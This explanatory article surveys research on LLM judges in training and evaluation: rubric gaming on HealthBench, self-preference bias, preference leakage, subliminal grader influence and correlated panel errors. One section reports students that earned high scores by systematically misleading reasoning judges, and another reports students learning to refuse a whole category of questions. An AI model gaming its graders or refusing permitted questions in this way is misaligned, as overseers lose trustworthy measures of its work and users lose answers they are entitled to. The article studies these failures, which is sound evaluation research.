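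This is probably because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. In the training rubrics, 90 per cent of the weight was on including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9 per cent was on avoiding errors or unwanted material. The HealthBench rubrics were more balanced, at 76 and 23 per cent, and the disagreement there was smaller. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained student's HealthBench answers as more complete than the original model's but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

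The change in answer length is also consistent with this. During training, the student's HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, and its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Adjusting for the added length at the Hard set's rate would cancel the entire gain. This is only a rough estimate, because these conversations came from the full benchmark, for which that rate may be wrong.

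None of this proves that the original model gave better medical answers. In the rubric-free comparison, the judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. This is sensible in medicine, but it favours the original model's style. No physicians compared the pairs, either. The experiment does show that the same three judges can pick different winners depending on whether they have a rubric, which weakens any claim that rests on one kind of verdict.

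Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect some of the gaming without an outside judge. They had the student write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable the same student found those answers without the rubric. The more the student has learned to follow the rubric, the less difference removing it makes. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). Under GPT-4o-mini, it levelled off or reversed midway through training, at about the time the panel's scores did. The measure can show when to stop training, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out because it relies on the rubric.

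### Answers that mislead stronger judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind *Judging the Judges*, report a more extreme case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b's verdicts as the standard of quality and used its scores on a large set of answers to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a score, while others scored immediately. The small judges then graded several students during training, and gpt-oss-120b judged the students in the test.

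Students trained with the immediate scorers followed the usual pattern of reward hacking. Their rewards kept rising, but gpt-oss-120b eventually began to score them lower. Students trained with the reasoning judges did well on both measures. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these students had earned their high scores by systematically misleading the judges rather than by giving more useful answers.

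The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark that normally uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. On its creative-writing questions, a student built on Llama 3.1 8B won about 90 per cent of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Judged by the scores alone, this would be a striking example of claim (a), that a finished student outscores a larger model.

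Ordinary checks gave little warning. After training, the two kinds of small judge differed somewhat in how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, but the students they produced differed much more. The researchers had seen signs of such behaviour in early experiments and added a rule against it to the judges' instructions.

But the test judges were not fully independent of the training. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and Liu and colleagues found that access to this reasoning was essential to the result. GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. The experiment is strong evidence that a small student can mislead much stronger judges, but weaker evidence that it can mislead judges from unrelated model families.

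### A judge's own answers

Another common worry is that a judge favours text it wrote itself. This is hard to measure, because the judge's own answers may be better. Looking only at questions where the judge's answer was worse doesn't solve the problem, because those are questions the model finds hard, and a judge that couldn't find the right answer may also fail to recognise it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two with a baseline. They take questions that the judge got wrong and another model got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer. They then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and repeat the comparison:

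self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

If, for example, the two probabilities were 45 and 40 per cent, the judge's preference for its own text would account for 5 points, and ordinary mistakes on hard questions would account for the other 40. For tasks without a single right answer, such as translation, the method uses answers that other judges rated inferior.

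The researchers applied this baseline to four earlier experiments on self-preference, with 37,448 comparisons. Ordinary mistakes accounted for about 90 per cent of what the original methods had counted as self-preference. On MATH-500, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33 per cent and other models' wrong answers slightly more. GPT-4 was much less likely to vote for its own inferior news summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

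The remaining 10 per cent is concentrated in certain models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH-500 a probability of 54 per cent, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The MATH-500 result comes from just 20 questions, but the gap was 19 points on 50 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Asking judges to reason before voting helped some and made others worse.

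The baseline assumes that two wrong answers to the same question are about equally bad. This is more doubtful for translations than for mathematics, but the results held up when the researchers used only answers with the same mistake as the judge's own answer, or only answers from models of similar ability.

There is also direct evidence that some apparent self-preference reflects better work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the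 best. After the researchers accounted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same rating, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

Telling the judges who had made a selection changed their ratings. The average rating was about 4.9 when the prompt called a selection the judge's own and about 4.5 when it credited "another language model". The true source made no significant difference. Leaving authors' names out of the prompt is an easy way to prevent this labeling effect. The blind result is harder to apply to benchmarks, because the selections were lists of story ingredients and had no wording for a judge to find familiar.

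Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used ordinary written answers and did find self-preference in some capable judges. They compared answers from 20 models, treating two answers as equal if their scores from two other judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Several models that were good at telling strong answers from weak ones still favoured their own answers over equally rated ones. Having them compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average. The scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66). When human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample by quality, their groupings matched the automatic ones for 80 per cent of pairs.

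This bias does less harm in self-graded training than it might seem, because every attempt comes from the student, so a fixed bonus for the student's own text cancels out. In a test, however, a judge that is also a competitor, or belongs to the same family as one, can give a bonus to only one side.

### Judges related to the training data

One proposed cause of self-preference is that a judge favours text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. If so, the bias should extend to students that learned from the answers of the judge or a closely related model. Yang and colleagues list this problem, which researchers call preference leakage, among the known faults of model judges. It can affect comparisons in which GPT-4 both supplies the training answers and judges the test, as in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues. The win rate can't show whether the student learned to write better, to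 write more like GPT-4, or both.

A judge can also influence a student that never reads the judge's writing. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student writes lists of numbers or invented syllables, and the training grader is a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for a particular animal. In one version, the copy's prompt says that it loves elephants. The grader returns only scores, and the lists can't contain the animal's name. After training, the researchers ask the student about animals and compare its answers with those of a second student whose grader preferred a different animal.

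In 17 of 48 combinations of model, method, text and animals, the student's preference moved towards its grader's. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by only about 7 per cent, and the animals that students named hardly changed. The students were also very small, with one to two billion parameters. But the experiment shows that a grader's preference can reach its student by a route that nobody would find by reading the training data. When the researchers used graders from the other model family, they detected no transfer.

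A benchmark's test judge should be unrelated to the training grader and to any model that supplied training answers. Otherwise, a high score may partly measure how closely the student has learned to match the judge's preferences. This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked its own student highly in *Judging the Judges*.

### Why a panel can fail

A panel of judges should help when their mistakes are independent. If three judges each independently accept 30 per cent of wrong answers at random, a majority vote accepts 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6 per cent. With enough judges, the figure would approach zero.

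Adding judges helps less when their mistakes depend on the answer. In another invented example, 20 per cent of a student's wrong answers are persuasive, and each judge accepts 90 per cent of these but only 15 per cent of the others. Each judge still accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers overall. A majority of three judges accepts 24.3 per cent, and adding more judges can't bring this below 20 per cent, because most judges accept the persuasive answers.

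If training raises the persuasive share to 60 per cent, a single judge accepts 60 per cent of the wrong answers and a panel of three accepts 60.8 per cent. The panel is now slightly worse than one judge, and the judges' agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

| Wrong answers | One judge accepts | Majority of three accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Judges err independently | 30% | 21.6% |
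| 20% are persuasive | 30% | 24.3% |
| 60% are persuasive | 60% | 60.8% |

Judges seem to share many errors. The 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested all tended to accept failed attempts. In Yue and Vance's experiments, five judges from different developers rejected many of the same right answers, and students learned from these rejections to refuse a whole category of questions.

There is another hint in the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues, which had three judges from three companies. Each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of verdicts. Against human experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in medicine and a similar number in science, each scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1. Counting a criterion as failed only when all three judges rejected it gave 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The two kinds of agreement aren't directly comparable, because they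 come from different data and use different measures. Experts also disagree with one another, and 80 is within the range that earlier work has reported for them. Still, the combined verdicts were no closer to the experts' than those of the best single judge.

Training can sometimes remove a shared error. Sun and colleagues trained two open models as judges on about 100,000 labelled attempts, with one stage aimed specifically at failures that look like successes. These judges came closest to the accuracy of the most reliable commercial ones, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost. This works for a known weakness, but a student that trains against the improved judge could still learn to exploit a new one.

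### What other judges and people can fix

A judge from another model family removes the most direct forms of favouritism, because it didn't write any of the answers and probably had less influence on how the student writes. Changing the judge after training also exposes tricks that work on only one model. But a new judge won't correct a rubric that rewards completeness and doesn't penalise errors, and it may be just as likely to favour long answers or confident claims of success.

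People have knowledge that doesn't come from the same training text, and they can notice when an answer is strange in a way no rubric anticipated. For instance, only reading the answers revealed why the students in Liu and colleagues' study scored so well. But length also influences people. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation study, correcting for length removed much of the trained students' lead among human raters.

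Experts also disagree on difficult material. Zhao and colleagues had three physicians mark 1,296 criteria in one model's answers. Their automated grader agreed with the physicians' majority slightly better (macro-F1 0.930) than each physician agreed with a reference based on the other two (0.904). Agreement was high on calculations and lowest on whether an answer correctly applied medical evidence to the patient. On those criteria, the physicians' Cohen's κ ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding physicians could make the majority more stable, but some of these questions may have no settled answer.

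The automated grader marked answers from a model that had not trained against it, so the good result may not carry over to a student that has. A grader therefore needs to be checked again on the finished student's answers.

Time and money limit how much scoring people can do. Labelling and checking the 1,019 attempts in *OSReward* took about 800 hours. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have models score 2,000 answers and estimated that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Human checks of self-graded student models have usually been small. For example, Yuan and colleagues judged answers to 50 prompts, and a win rate from 50 comparisons has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points.

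It takes less expert time to have a model judge every answer and experts check a random sample of those it accepted. Suppose the judge accepts 75 per cent of a student's answers on a large test, and experts find that 33 of 100 accepted answers are wrong. If the judge rejected no right answers, the student's accuracy is about 0.75 × 0.67, or 50 per cent, as in the opening calculation. Sampling error from the 100 checks alone gives this estimate a standard error of 3.5 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 310 checks. Experts would have to repeat the work for every model in the comparison, because each has its own *f*. With separate random samples, they would need to check about 2,500 accepted answers from each of two such models to clearly detect a true difference of 2 points.
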